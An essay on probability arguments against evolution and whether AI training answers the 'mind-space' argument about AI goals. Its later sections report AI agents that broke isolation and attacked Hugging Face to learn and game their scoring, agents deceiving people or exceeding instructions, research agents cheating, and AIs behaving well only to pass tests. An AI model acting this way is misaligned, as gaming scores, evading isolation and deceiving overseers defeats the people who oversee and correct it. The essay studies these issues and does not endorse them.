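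- The chance of filling 15 sites correctly is 1 in 20¹⁵, or about 1 in 3 × 10¹⁹. Rounded, this is 1 in 10²⁰.
- Life needs about 2,000 enzymes, so the chance of getting them all is 1 in 10²⁰ multiplied by itself 2,000 times, which is 1 in 10⁴⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

The calculation rests on four assumptions: all the enzymes must appear in a single trial, each is drawn independently of the others, only one choice of amino acids works at the key sites, and no partial set survives to the next trial. Relaxing these assumptions one at a time shows that some matter more than others.

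The website Was Darwin Wrong credits the biologist Stuart Kauffman with the point that we should count any workable set of enzymes, not just the set that evolution happened to find. Suppose, generously, that this makes each enzyme a billion times easier to get. The chance of getting all 2,000 at once is still only 1 in 10²²'⁰⁰⁰. If we instead drop the assumption that the enzymes arose independently, the odds improve more. Cells sometimes copy a gene by accident, and the spare copy can then change into a gene for a related enzyme. If all 2,000 enzymes came from 100 originals this way, chance would have to supply only those 100, but the odds of getting them together would still be 1 in 10²'⁰⁰⁰.

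If an enzyme stays once it has appeared, and each new trial redraws only the missing ones, Wickramasinghe's odds for each enzyme give an average of about 8 × 10²⁰ trials instead of 10⁴⁰'⁰⁰⁰. According to a book excerpt on Bookmate, Hoyle and Wickramasinghe didn't consider odds of similar size, 1 in 10²⁰ for one enzyme, hopeless given the size of the oceans and the billions of years available. The odds became absurd only when they required every enzyme to appear in the same trial.

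Hoyle knew that biologists would propose starting with simple enzymes and improving them gradually. He called this answer "deceitful" because, he argued, it hides the improbability in whatever environment guides the improvement. William Dembski, an intelligent-design advocate, later developed this objection using the No Free Lunch theorems. Even if Hoyle is right that the environment needs explaining, he and Wickramasinghe calculated the figure of 10⁴⁰'⁰⁰⁰ for what they called random shuffling, so it is not the odds against gradual evolution.

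In his 2022 book *The Failures of Mathematical Anti-Evolutionism*, the mathematician Jason Rosenhouse finds the same pattern in many such arguments. Their proponents count the possible sequences, treat them all as equally likely, and leave out natural selection. Science Meets Religion's *Do probability arguments refute evolution?* (2025) applies this criticism to alpha-globin, part of the molecule that carries oxygen in blood. Human alpha-globin has 141 amino acids, so critics of evolution put its probability at 1 in 20¹⁴¹, or about 1 in 10¹⁸³. But biologists think it came from a long series of earlier molecules, each useful at the time.

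Science Meets Religion also compares the alpha-globin figure to the odds against an ordinary hand of cards, calculated after the deal. Any 13 cards in a given order have a probability of about 1 in 4 × 10²¹, but being dealt them isn't evidence of cheating. This comparison is weaker because one hand is as unremarkable as another, whereas most amino acid chains can't carry oxygen, and we could have described that ability before finding a molecule that had it. The protein's success therefore needs an explanation, which natural selection provides.

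### Cumulative selection

The biologist Richard Dawkins gave the best-known illustration in his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. A monkey using a keyboard with 26 capital letters and a space bar has to type METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, a line from *Hamlet*. The line has 28 characters including spaces. There are 27²⁸ strings of that length, or about 10⁴⁰, so a monkey that starts afresh after every failure needs about 10⁴⁰ attempts on average.

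Cumulative selection is selection in repeated rounds, each starting from what the last one kept. In its simplest form, the monkey retypes only the characters that are still wrong. A character is still wrong after *r* rounds if it has missed every time, which has probability (26/27)ʳ. The probability that all 28 are right by then is therefore

(1 − (26/27)ʳ)²⁸

Another round is needed whenever the phrase is unfinished. To find the average number of rounds, we add up the probability that the phrase is still unfinished after 0 rounds, after 1 round, after 2 rounds, and so on:

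Σ [1 − (1 − (26/27)ʳ)²⁸] ≈ 105, summing over *r* = 0, 1, 2, …

Progress is quick at first and slow at the end. After 18 rounds about half the characters are right, and after 88 rounds one is still wrong on average. The monkey has a 98.5 percent chance of finishing within 200 rounds.

Dawkins's program makes many copies of a phrase with occasional errors, keeps the copy closest to the target, and then copies that one. A copy can lose a correct letter, but the program chooses the best of many copies each time. In the run he printed, it reached the target in 43 generations.

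Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, worked out the general case. For a word of *L* letters from an alphabet of *K*, starting afresh takes *K*ᴸ rounds on average. If correct letters are kept, the average is very close to

(ln *L* + 0.577) / ln(*K*/(*K* − 1)) + 1/2

where ln is the natural logarithm. For long words and large alphabets, this is roughly *K* ln *L*. Doubling the length of the monkey's phrase to 56 characters would raise the number of strings from about 10⁴⁰ to about 10⁸⁰, but would add only about 18 rounds to the cumulative search.

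Keeping correct letters saves far more time than working on many letters at once, although Wilf and Ewens describe the difference as one between working "in series" and "in parallel". If the monkey worked on one character at a time and moved on only when it was right, it would need 28 × 27 = 756 keystrokes on average. That is more than the 105 rounds, but far less than 10⁴⁰.

Wilf and Ewens's biological example has 20,000 genes, each of which must be replaced by a better version. They estimate that a population with a million births a year produces about 250 new mutations in each gene every year, and guess that one mutation in 10,000 is an improvement. Each gene then has about a 1 in 40 chance of improving each year, so they set *K* at 40 and *L* at 20,000. Starting afresh each round would take 40²⁰⁰⁰⁰ rounds, or about 10³²⁰⁴¹, although Wilf and Ewens print 10³⁴⁰⁴⁰. Keeping the improvements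 reduces this to about 390 rounds by their rough formula, or 414 by the fuller one above.

Wilf and Ewens's model shows that a huge number of possible outcomes does not by itself make a search slow. Its results aren't estimates of how many years evolution took. Wilf and Ewens acknowledge that many helpful mutations die out by chance before they spread. Their model also assumes that every gene can be improved whatever state the others are in.

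Dawkins warned that the phrase is misleading because evolution has no distant target. Natural selection favours whatever helps an organism survive and reproduce now. In the Ebon Musings version of the junkyard, the tornado passes through repeatedly, leaves useful assemblies of parts intact, and may produce a station wagon or a computer instead of a 747. Cumulative selection keeps its advantage without a target, as long as partial successes are useful in themselves.

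### When partial success earns nothing

Suppose the monkey's assistant can recognise only complete blocks of the phrase. The assistant keeps a block once every character in it is right, and until then the monkey retypes the whole block each round. The average number of rounds depends on the size of the blocks.

| Characters that must be right together | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 105 |
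| 4 | 1.4 million |
| 7 | 22 billion |
| 14 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |
| 28 | 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ |

The bottom row is the original random search. Selection still operates there, since the assistant will keep the full phrase if it ever appears, but it doesn't help find the phrase. *Robust morphogenesis by chaotic dynamics* gives a similar result for strings of zeros and ones. Searching for a string of *m* digits as *k* equal blocks, one after another, takes time proportional to *k* × 2 to the power of *m*/*k*, so dividing the task into smaller pieces speeds it up exponentially.

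In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues asked how long a population would take to find a new function when selection does not guide it there. They modelled a gene as a sequence of *L* letters from the four-letter alphabet of DNA. The target is one ideal sequence plus every sequence that differs from it in at most a given fraction of positions. Outside the target, all sequences are equally fit, so mutations accumulate at random.

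They found that if the target includes sequences that differ from the ideal in more than three-quarters of their positions, the average search time is polynomial in *L*, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of *L*. If every sequence in the target differs from the ideal in fewer than three-quarters of its positions, the time grows exponentially.

A random sequence matches the ideal in about a quarter of its positions, and random mutation keeps pulling the population back to that level. If a gene of 1,000 letters matches the ideal in 500 places, a random mutation spoils a correct letter half the time. It hits a wrong letter equally often, but only one of the three possible changes corrects it. A mutation is therefore three times as likely to move the gene away from the ideal as towards it.

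This makes the search extremely long even for a very large target. If 500 correct letters out of 1,000 were enough, about 10⁵³⁸ sequences would work. But to reach one of them, a gene that starts as a typical random sequence must at some point go from 400 correct letters to 500, and throughout that stretch it is at least twice as likely to lose a correct letter as to gain one. A result in *Detailed proofs for "The time scale of evolutionary innovation"*, the supplement to the paper, implies that crossing this stretch takes at least 2⁹⁹ mutations on average, or about 6 × 10²⁹. Bacteria that divided every 20 minutes would have had only about 10¹⁴ generations in 3.5 billion years.

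Chatterjee and colleagues also show that several obvious remedies fail. Running many searches at once doesn't help unless their number also grows exponentially with *L*. Recombination, the mixing of genes from different individuals, speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to *L*. Even scattering many targets at random, each with a slope of increasing fitness around it, doesn't always make the search time polynomial, because a population can take exponential time to find the bottom of a slope.

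These results don't contradict Wilf and Ewens, whose model assumes that selection rewards every correct letter from the start and that no correct letter is ever lost. Less perfect selection can also work. The supplement shows that the search time grows no faster than *L*² if, at every step, the sequence is at least as likely to move towards the target as away from it. When only one letter of 1,000 is wrong, random mutations spoil correct letters about 3,000 times as often as they fix the wrong one. Selection then has to discard nearly all the harmful changes, which it can do only if they make a noticeable difference to fitness.

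Chatterjee and colleagues describe a "regeneration process" that can find some targets without such guidance. Suppose accidental gene copying keeps producing new sequences that are only two mutations away from a useful one. With 1,000 letters, the chance that the next two mutations are the right ones is 1/1,500 × 1/3,000, or 1 in 4.5 million. A single lineage that started this close would probably drift away and take an exponential time to return, but a steady supply of fresh copies makes an early success likely. The number of copies needed grows only polynomially with the length of the gene if the number of missing mutations stays fixed. The process also needs an existing gene that happens to be close to the target, so new functions found this way are modifications of existing genes.

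### How common are working proteins?

Whether real organisms have useful partial successes is a question for biology. John Maynard Smith addressed it in 1970 by imagining a space of all possible proteins in which two proteins are neighbours if they differ by one amino acid. He compared evolution to a game in which a player changes one letter at a time and must always have a real word:

WORD → WORE → GORE → GONE → GENE

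Natural selection can cross protein space in the same way if working proteins form connected paths. A protein of 100 amino acids has 100 × 19 = 1,900 neighbours that each differ from it by one amino acid. Maynard Smith argued that evolution could continue if, on average, at least one neighbour of a working protein also works. This condition can be met even if almost none of all possible proteins work, as long as those that do lie close together.

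Experimenters have nevertheless tried to estimate the overall share, and two of their results differ greatly. In 2001, Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made about 6 × 10¹² proteins of 80 random amino acids each and looked for any that could attach to ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. They used mRNA display, which attaches each protein to the RNA that encodes it, as *High throughput sequencing of in vitro selections of mRNA-displayed peptides* explains. Researchers can then copy the RNA of the successful proteins and repeat the selection. Keefe and Szostak found four unrelated families of ATP-binding proteins and estimated that about one random protein in 10¹¹ can attach to ATP.

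In 2004, Douglas Axe estimated that about 1 in 10⁷⁷ amino acid sequences of a certain length could do a particular enzyme's job, a figure that advocates of intelligent design often cite. The enzyme protects bacteria from penicillin, and he used a weakened version of a part of it about 150 amino acids long. He randomised small groups of amino acids in this part, keeping the general pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling ones, and tested how often the bacteria still survived. From these tests he extrapolated to the whole part, and then to any structure of similar size that could do the same job.

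The estimates differ partly because they concern different tasks. Attaching to ATP is easier than speeding up a particular chemical reaction, which requires a stable fold with several amino acids held in exact positions. *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein* describes a descendant of Keefe and Szostak's proteins that stayed folded only when there was plenty of ATP. Researchers therefore put its variants through another round of selection, with increasing amounts of a chemical that unfolds proteins. Critics can fairly say that the original proteins were much cruder than modern enzymes, but cumulative selection can start with a crude protein as long as it does something useful.

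The methods also differ. Keefe and Szostak drew random proteins and counted successes, while Axe extrapolated from small changes to one enzyme by multiplying probabilities across positions, so a small error at each position changes his figure greatly. If an average of 38 percent of amino acids are acceptable at each of 150 positions, independently of the others, about one sequence in 10⁶³ works. If the average is 50 percent, about one in 10⁴⁵ does. Axe's figure also depends on his having started with a weakened enzyme, which can tolerate less further damage than a healthy one.

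Even the way random proteins are sampled can affect the result. *Comparison of the Frequency of Functional SH3 Domains with Different Limited Sets* reports a test on SH3 domains, small protein parts that attach to other proteins. The experimenters filled the same randomised positions from two limited sets of amino acids. Three rounds of selection raised the share of working proteins with one set, but five rounds did not raise it with the other.

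But whether evolution gets stuck depends on how working proteins are distributed through protein space, which neither Axe's figure nor Keefe and Szostak's measures. If working proteins were scattered evenly, a protein with 1,900 neighbours would almost certainly be isolated even if 1 in 10¹¹ proteins worked. If they are clustered, evolution might not get stuck even if only 1 in 10⁷⁷ worked.

Wickramasinghe's own assumptions imply that working enzymes are heavily clustered. If only 15 sites of a 200-link enzyme are fixed, a working enzyme has 200 × 19 = 3,800 possible single-link changes, and the 3,515 at the other 185 sites all leave it working. Alpha-globin also varies greatly between species while doing much the same job. This shows that proteins can change a lot without failing, but not that there is a path from every protein to every useful new function.

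Experiments on living things provide more direct evidence for such paths in particular cases. Science Meets Religion describes one from Richard Lenski's laboratory, in which a virus lost access to nearly all the molecules it normally used to attach to bacteria. In 24 of 96 separate populations, the virus evolved to use a different molecule, in as little as 15 days. The successful populations had essentially the same four mutations. That many successes would be very surprising if all four mutations had to arise together in one virus, so some probably spread before the others appeared.

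### Before the first replicator

Cumulative selection doesn't explain how selection itself began, because it requires something that copies itself, passes on its changes, and leaves more copies when it works better. Before the first replicator existed, a useful arrangement of molecules had no offspring to inherit its advantages. An argument from improbability still has some force on the question of how that replicator arose, which was Hoyle's original subject.

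His calculation fails here too, because origin-of-life researchers don't think life began with 2,000 modern enzymes. Many of them think an early replicator was made of RNA, a relative of DNA that can both store information and speed up reactions. If they're right, the difficulty of getting life started depends on the length of the shortest self-copying RNA and on how many sequences of that length can copy themselves.

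A rough calculation shows how much these unknowns matter. RNA has four letters, so there are about 10²⁴ sequences of 40 letters, and a set with one molecule of each would weigh less than 30 kilograms. A complete set of the roughly 10⁶⁰ sequences of 100 letters would weigh tens of millions of times as much as the Sun. If only one of these 100-letter sequences could copy itself, a random search would be hopeless. But if one in 10²⁰ could, about five grams of random RNA would contain one such molecule on average. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

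Chemistry might also favour some molecules over others, in which case counting sequences would give the wrong probability. According to Science Meets Religion, researchers in 1999 thought it was a "near miracle" that RNA's building blocks appeared on the early Earth. In 2009, John Sutherland's team made two of the four building blocks from chemicals that were plausibly present then, and in 2018 another team found a single process that made all four. These results help explain how the building blocks formed, but not how they joined into long chains or how a chain began copying itself.

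Perhaps no single molecule had to reproduce on its own. *Approaches to the Origin of Life on Earth* describes pairs of RNA molecules, found in the laboratory, that help produce each other. The target would then be any self-sustaining group of molecules, and its probability would depend on how often an arbitrary molecule speeds up an arbitrary reaction. The chemist Robert Shapiro thought that RNA was too complicated to have arisen spontaneously, and proposed that a self-sustaining network of simpler reactions came first. He concluded that life might be quite common in the universe. Hoyle also thought a chance origin far too improbable, but he concluded that an intelligence had designed life.

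## Does training answer the mind-space argument as natural selection answers the tornado argument?

Natural selection couldn't begin until something could copy itself. AI developers don't have this difficulty, because training is already a working selection process. Training produces capable AIs for much the same reason that natural selection produces working organisms. But the mind-space argument is about an AI's goals, and developers can reward an AI only for what it does.

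A neural network starts with random weights, and its output is noise. Gyges compares the chance that such a network would do anything useful to the chance that a complete brain would form by accident. To train the network, developers give it an example, score its output, and apply gradient descent, which calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would improve the score. They adjust all the weights a little in the better direction and go on to the next example.

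A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is first trained on an enormous amount of human writing and scored on how well it predicts the next word. Later, developers score whole answers, often by asking people which of two they prefer. A slightly better answer usually gets a slightly better score, so training rewards the partial successes that a cumulative search depends on.

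### Searching from what people already have

Gyges argues that developers choose training objectives for human purposes, rather than at random from all possible objectives, and mostly use data that humans produced. Current methods also need so much data that it would be hard to build a capable AI without teaching it a lot about people. A developer who wanted to avoid this would have to leave out all language, among other things. Gyges allows for exceptions, such as systems trained only on pure mathematics, and expects them to learn few human-friendly values.

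New AI systems also resemble the ones before them. Gyges compares this to the proteins that let us see red and green, which are about 96 percent similar. Either protein would be very hard to assemble from nothing, but evolution could easily make one by modifying the other. Developers likewise start from existing data and systems, so they need to understand only the minds they could reach from there, much as an engineer can tell whether a bridge will hold without listing every possible arrangement of steel and concrete. On this view, a new system goes badly wrong only if researchers greatly misjudge how much it differs from existing systems or how well they understand those systems.

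In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) give an example of such steps. They say that OpenAI's language models became much better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it in later versions, not because of any single theoretical discovery. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this can continue once an AI is strong enough to resist correction. Barnett and colleagues reply that AIs will pass through many intermediate levels of power, which will give developers time to notice problems.

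Critics of the mind-space argument have made similar comparisons with other things people make. Almost any random string of letters is gibberish, but libraries are full of readable books. Almost any program chosen at random would crash, but most programs people use run fairly well because programmers write them for a purpose, test them and fix the faults.

In 2026, a critic of the mind-space argument suggested that perhaps only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Most of the others might produce shapeless lumps of brain. Someone who knew only this would expect intelligent animals to have no legs, yet natural selection has produced legs repeatedly. The critic concluded only that nobody knows how hard it is to set up a selection process that makes AIs spare humanity as reliably as evolution gives animals legs,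 and that we can't work it out from the number of possible minds.

These comparisons are a good answer to the mind-space argument's third premise, that training is no better at finding friendly goals than a random draw. Training favours some parts of mind space over others, so an AI that has learned from billions of pages of human writing is not a random sample of possible minds, and its goals probably aren't either. Anyone who says that friendly goals are "vanishingly unlikely" therefore needs a reason based on how training works.

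However, an AI with humanlike values could still be unfriendly. Human writing includes cruelty, fraud and plans for conquest, and Gyges accepts that many values concerning humans would be bad for humans. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AIs behaving badly, including an AI that blackmailed someone in a test and a chatbot that praised Hitler, as evidence that AIs have "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and antisemitism are familiar human behaviour, and also rare in AIs. This is a fair objection to the word "alien", but a very powerful AI with the drives of a human blackmailer would still not have friendly goals in the sense that matters here.

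Gyges also sees an inconsistency in Yudkowsky's recommendation to make humans more intelligent, for instance by genetic engineering, before anyone builds a superintelligence. Gyges asks why careful changes to existing AIs can't lead somewhere good if careful changes to human minds can. Researchers can at least read every weight in an AI, whereas brains are very hard to inspect. But Yudkowsky has a reason to treat the two cases differently. Genetically enhanced people would start with human motives, while a language model starts with human writing, and the dispute is about whether the model acquires any of the motives behind that writing.

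### Rewarding behaviour and rewarding goals

Programmers can easily see when a program crashes, so they know what to fix. Natural selection doesn't need anyone to look. An animal works if it survives and leaves offspring, whatever the reason. So natural selection favors exactly the property that is supposed to be improbable in the tornado argument.

The mind-space argument is about how improbable certain goals are, but training rewards behavior. Suppose three AIs each give a user the same honest medical advice. The first wants the user to get better. The second wants a high score. The third wants developers to release it so that it can later pursue some other project, and it has worked out that honest advice will help. The three answers earn the same score, so the score gives gradient descent no basis for changing one AI's goal rather than another's.

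Selection can still help a great deal. Suppose that of 1,000 candidate AIs, 900 give harmful advice, 60 give good advice because they have friendly goals, and 40 give good advice because they aim for high scores. A test that rejects the 900 harmful advisers raises the friendly share from 6 percent to 60 percent. If 10 candidates had friendly goals and 90 aimed for high scores, the same test would raise the friendly share from 1 percent to 10 percent. The share grows tenfold in both cases, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't raise it further, because every remaining candidate would pass them.

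A new test can raise it if the AIs that want high scores behave differently in that test. For example, developers might leave an AI a chance to change its own score and see whether it does. But they have to think of the situation, and the AI must not recognise it as a test.

These numbers are only an illustration. Real training doesn't choose among finished candidates, and when several goals would produce the same good behaviour, it may be much more likely to reach one of them than another. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules when simple and complicated ones fit the examples equally well, so training is less likely to produce a bizarre goal just because many bizarre goals would fit. But nobody has shown that a friendly goal is the simplest rule behind good behaviour, and "get a high score" is also quite simple.

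Natural selection has left some traits alone because nothing tested them. Tigers are bright orange, which looks like poor camouflage to a human, but the deer they hunt can't easily tell orange from green, so the colour does the tiger little harm. If deer suddenly acquired human eyesight, it would become a serious handicap. Similarly, an AI's reasons for behaving well might make little difference until the AI has enough power to act on them in new ways.

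Because of this worry, Yudkowsky and Soares discount most of the good behaviour seen so far. They argue in their book's online material, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, that a chatbot's friendliness is little evidence of friendly motives, because developers trained it "over and over and over" until it talked that way. They add that many goals could make an AI enjoy playing a nice character, and that most of these would end badly if the AI pursued them hard enough.

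Barnett and colleagues reply that we could say the same about anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or planning to poison everybody. It would be silly to suspect the coworker just because most possible motives for sharing cookies may not be generous.

They are right that we learn nothing here by counting motives. But we trust the coworker mainly because we know a lot about people, who seldom poison their colleagues. We have much less experience of AIs. The coworker's employer also did not spend months adjusting the coworker's brain until the coworker brought cookies. When someone has trained a system to look friendly, its friendly behavior is weaker evidence of friendly goals than it would be in a person. It is still some evidence, because an AI with hostile goals would have to conceal them consistently in millions of conversations, while a friendly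 one could behave as it wanted to.

### Humans as a product of selection

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares draw a second lesson from evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, but few people make it their main goal to have as many descendants as possible, and many use contraception. A taste for sugar and fat helped our ancestors survive when both were scarce, and now it draws people to ice cream, which didn't exist when the taste evolved. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would have been hard to predict ice cream, or the peacock's tail, from the fact that evolution selects for reproduction.

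They expect the goals of AIs to be just as hard to predict, and give three reasons in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote. What developers think they are asking for may differ from what they train the AI to do. The motives that form inside the AI may differ from both. And as the AI gains power, it may satisfy those motives in ways that nobody saw while it was weak.

Natural selection, the process that defeats the tornado argument, was very good at producing animals that reproduce, but in our case it did so without producing minds that aim at reproduction. Someone who compares training to natural selection to show that training can hit a small target should therefore also consider this less reassuring result.

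Quintin Pope thinks that half is misleading. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) is mainly about whether AI abilities will leap ahead as suddenly as human abilities did, but it also contains an argument about values. Evolution, he says, never trained a human mind directly. It changed genes, and genes build a brain that does its own learning. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it does so about 1.2 billion times in its first twenty years. Evolution makes one small adjustment to the genes, and the next generation of brains starts learning from the beginning.

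By this account, it isn't surprising that people don't want what evolution selected for. Their genes gave them a way of learning and some basic likes and dislikes, and everything else came from experience. AI developers, by contrast, directly adjust the network that produces the behaviour. To repeat what happened with evolution, Pope says, they would have to build a second learning process inside the AI, leave human values out of what it learns from, give it billions of times more learning than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He thinks no sensible developer would do this, even one who cared only about making AIs more capable.

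Pope also rejects the idea that modern humans are like an AI that behaves well in training and badly after its release. Mammoth hunters and ice cream buyers are different people who learned in different surroundings, so he compares them to two separately trained AIs. A closer parallel to a released AI would be one adult who moves to an unfamiliar place.

Barnett and colleagues develop the same objection and conclude that "you do get what you train for". They point out that the human genome contains far less information than the brain, so evolution can shape motives only roughly, whereas gradient descent can adjust every part of a network. They consider a child's upbringing a better comparison for training than evolution. A child who grows up where everybody thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

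But the child's genes also influence its values. A commenter on *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, another of Pope's essays, says that humans have a range of possible values and an inherited strategy for choosing among them by learning from parents and surroundings. A crocodile raised in the same household wouldn't develop views about interest. An AI lacks the child's genes, so it might draw different lessons from the same upbringing. Unlike the crocodile, though, it has detailed knowledge of what people write about right and wrong.

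A summary of *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* includes a further reply from Pope about ice cream. There was no ice cream when human tastes evolved, so evolution had no chance to select against liking it. AI developers can present a system with the temptation they are worried about and penalise it for giving in. This is an advantage over evolution as long as developers can foresee the temptation and make it convincing. They can easily do so for flattery or cheating on a programming task. It is much harder to convince an AI that it could take over the world and then observe what it does.

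Pope seems right that evolution's failure is weak evidence of how far an AI's goals will be from what its developers intended, because evolution had such indirect control over human motives. But gradient descent, which can adjust every weight, is still guided by a score for behaviour. Developers have far finer control than evolution did over how an AI acts in training, but they have no separate score for why it acts that way.

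Pope goes too far when he says that, once we understand why humans turned out as they did and see that the cause is absent in AI, we shouldn't mention evolution even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this rule would also exclude most other arguments from past cases, since the details never match exactly. Human evolution remains a clear example of selection for one thing producing minds that want another, so it shows that this can happen. But a single example with such an unusual cause can't show how often it will happen with AIs.

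*We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* disputes Pope's history instead, particularly his claim that whatever an animal learns is lost when it dies. Some young birds learn their songs from adults, for example, so learning can pass between generations without human culture. This matters for his argument about sudden leaps in ability but doesn't much affect his point about values, because evolution's control over motives is indirect whether or not animals learn from each other.

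*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* instead judges evolution by its results. If success means making copies of genes, humans are a great success, with more than eight billion alive. People who worry about AI fear an outcome worth nothing by human standards, and human evolution came nowhere near a failure of that kind when measured by copies of genes.

This shows that imperfect motives can still produce good results. But they did so when wanting sex and loving children usually led to more descendants. Now that people can easily have sex without having children, couples in many rich countries have fewer than the roughly two children needed to keep the population steady. The good result depended partly on people's lack of power over their own reproduction, so this example isn't a very comforting model for AIs that are about to gain power.

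### Agents that pursued the score

Recent evidence from trained systems is relevant to both halves of the comparison. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI was testing these agents on a set of hacking tasks, and many of them had tasks that a mistake had made impossible. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened.

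METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 records of individual agents at work, including their written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other. It reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the automatic scoring worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, says the most common reason in the agents' reasoning was to learn enough about the scoring to trick it. The agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

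The agents' behaviour here followed the score instead of what the people who set the tasks wanted, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers may not get what they think they are asking for. But it looks nothing like a random draw from mind space, because the agents pursued success on the test in front of them, which is very close to what developers reward. Even though the result was bad, training seems to have strongly influenced their conduct.

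But the investigation can't establish what the agents' goals were. An agent's written reasoning is good evidence of what it was trying to do at that moment, but weaker evidence of what it would do with much more power or with no test to pass. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable, and they couldn't run experiments on the unreleased model behind most of the activity. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* complained that the agreed questions left out how and why the conduct arose. Impossible tasks may have encouraged the conduct, since cheating was the only way to pass them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to study how such motives develop during training and use.

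A broader review supports the same conclusion. METR's *June 2026 progress report* found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or seem to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. We would expect this pattern from AIs that care about little beyond the current task. We would also expect it from AIs that wanted lasting power but were too weak to get it or too cautious to try, though there is no particular evidence for that explanation.

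### Ten failures that training reduced

The most encouraging evidence comes from an experiment published in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could find training methods that make other AIs behave better. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, power seeking and revealing private information. For each, five agents based on the model Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods and tried them on a small language model with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on a single chip.

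The agents tried to improve the model's results on three to five public tests of the bad behaviour. They never saw the questions in those tests, and Chen and colleagues kept one further test secret from them. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten behaviours, the agents found methods that improved the results, and the leading method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all comparisons under Petri, an automated audit in which another AI invents new situations and talks with the model over several turns. But when agents worked on just one public test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

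Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best methods scored higher on all seven. For deception, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20 percent for the human ideas. The comparison was unequal because the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, while the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results.

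The agents mitigated the problems but did not eliminate them. In additional runs on flattery, the full system closed only 23 to 29 percent of the gap. The models also got worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by up to 12 percentage points, although each drop was within the margin of error that Chen and colleagues allowed.

In a separate trial closer to real development, the model Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on the Petri audit. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72 percent.

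The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that good behaviour is too rare for training to find. Developers, or agents working for them, can start from a badly behaved model and reach a better one in small steps. The improvement extends to situations they didn't train on, which makes it less likely that the models merely learned the tests.

It is much weaker evidence about goals. The public tests, the hidden test and the Petri audit all measure behaviour, so an AI that behaved well for the wrong reasons could pass them all. The small models probably aren't capable of such elaborate deception, which makes the results easier to trust but less relevant to a very powerful AI. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods apply only to failures that somebody can already measure. They also didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive later training on other tasks.

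The agents that did the research sometimes cheated as well. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. The agents mostly cheated by rerunning the same method, hoping for a lucky score. None of these attempts became a reported result. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three other projects in which agents did similar research. The agents sometimes cheated openly, and the scores they were trying to raise often didn't measure what the researchers cared about. Researchers who read the records also tended to misunderstand what the agents had done.

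*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains why this could become a serious problem where there is no reliable test and humans have to judge the work. Training AIs to satisfy human reviewers removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a research paper contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and training removes 99 percent of the obvious ones but only 10 percent of the subtle ones. Fewer than half of the errors remain, but about 99 percent of those are subtle. The work looks far better, but a reviewer has almost no chance of seeing what is still wrong with it.

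## Does a selection process only move the improbability to the choice of process?

Selection makes some improbable results likely, but only if the process suits the target. The assistant who kept the monkey's correct letters had to know the phrase, and AI developers have to choose what to reward. An opponent can therefore reply that selection only moves the improbability to the choice of process, because if very few processes would find the target, we still have to explain how we came to have one of them. Hoyle had this objection in mind when he called gradual improvement a deceitful answer. William Dembski turned it into a mathematical argument in his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*.

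### The No Free Lunch theorem

Dembski took his title from a theorem about computer searches that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Let *V* be a finite set of |*V*| points and *S* a finite set of |*S*| values. A function gives each point one of the values, so there are |*S*| to the power of |*V*| functions. A search algorithm looks at one point at a time, chooses the next point based on the values found so far, and never looks at the same point twice. According to the theorem, for any number of looks *k* and any event that depends only on the first *k* values found, such as at least one of them being high, the probability of the event averaged over all the functions is the same for every algorithm.

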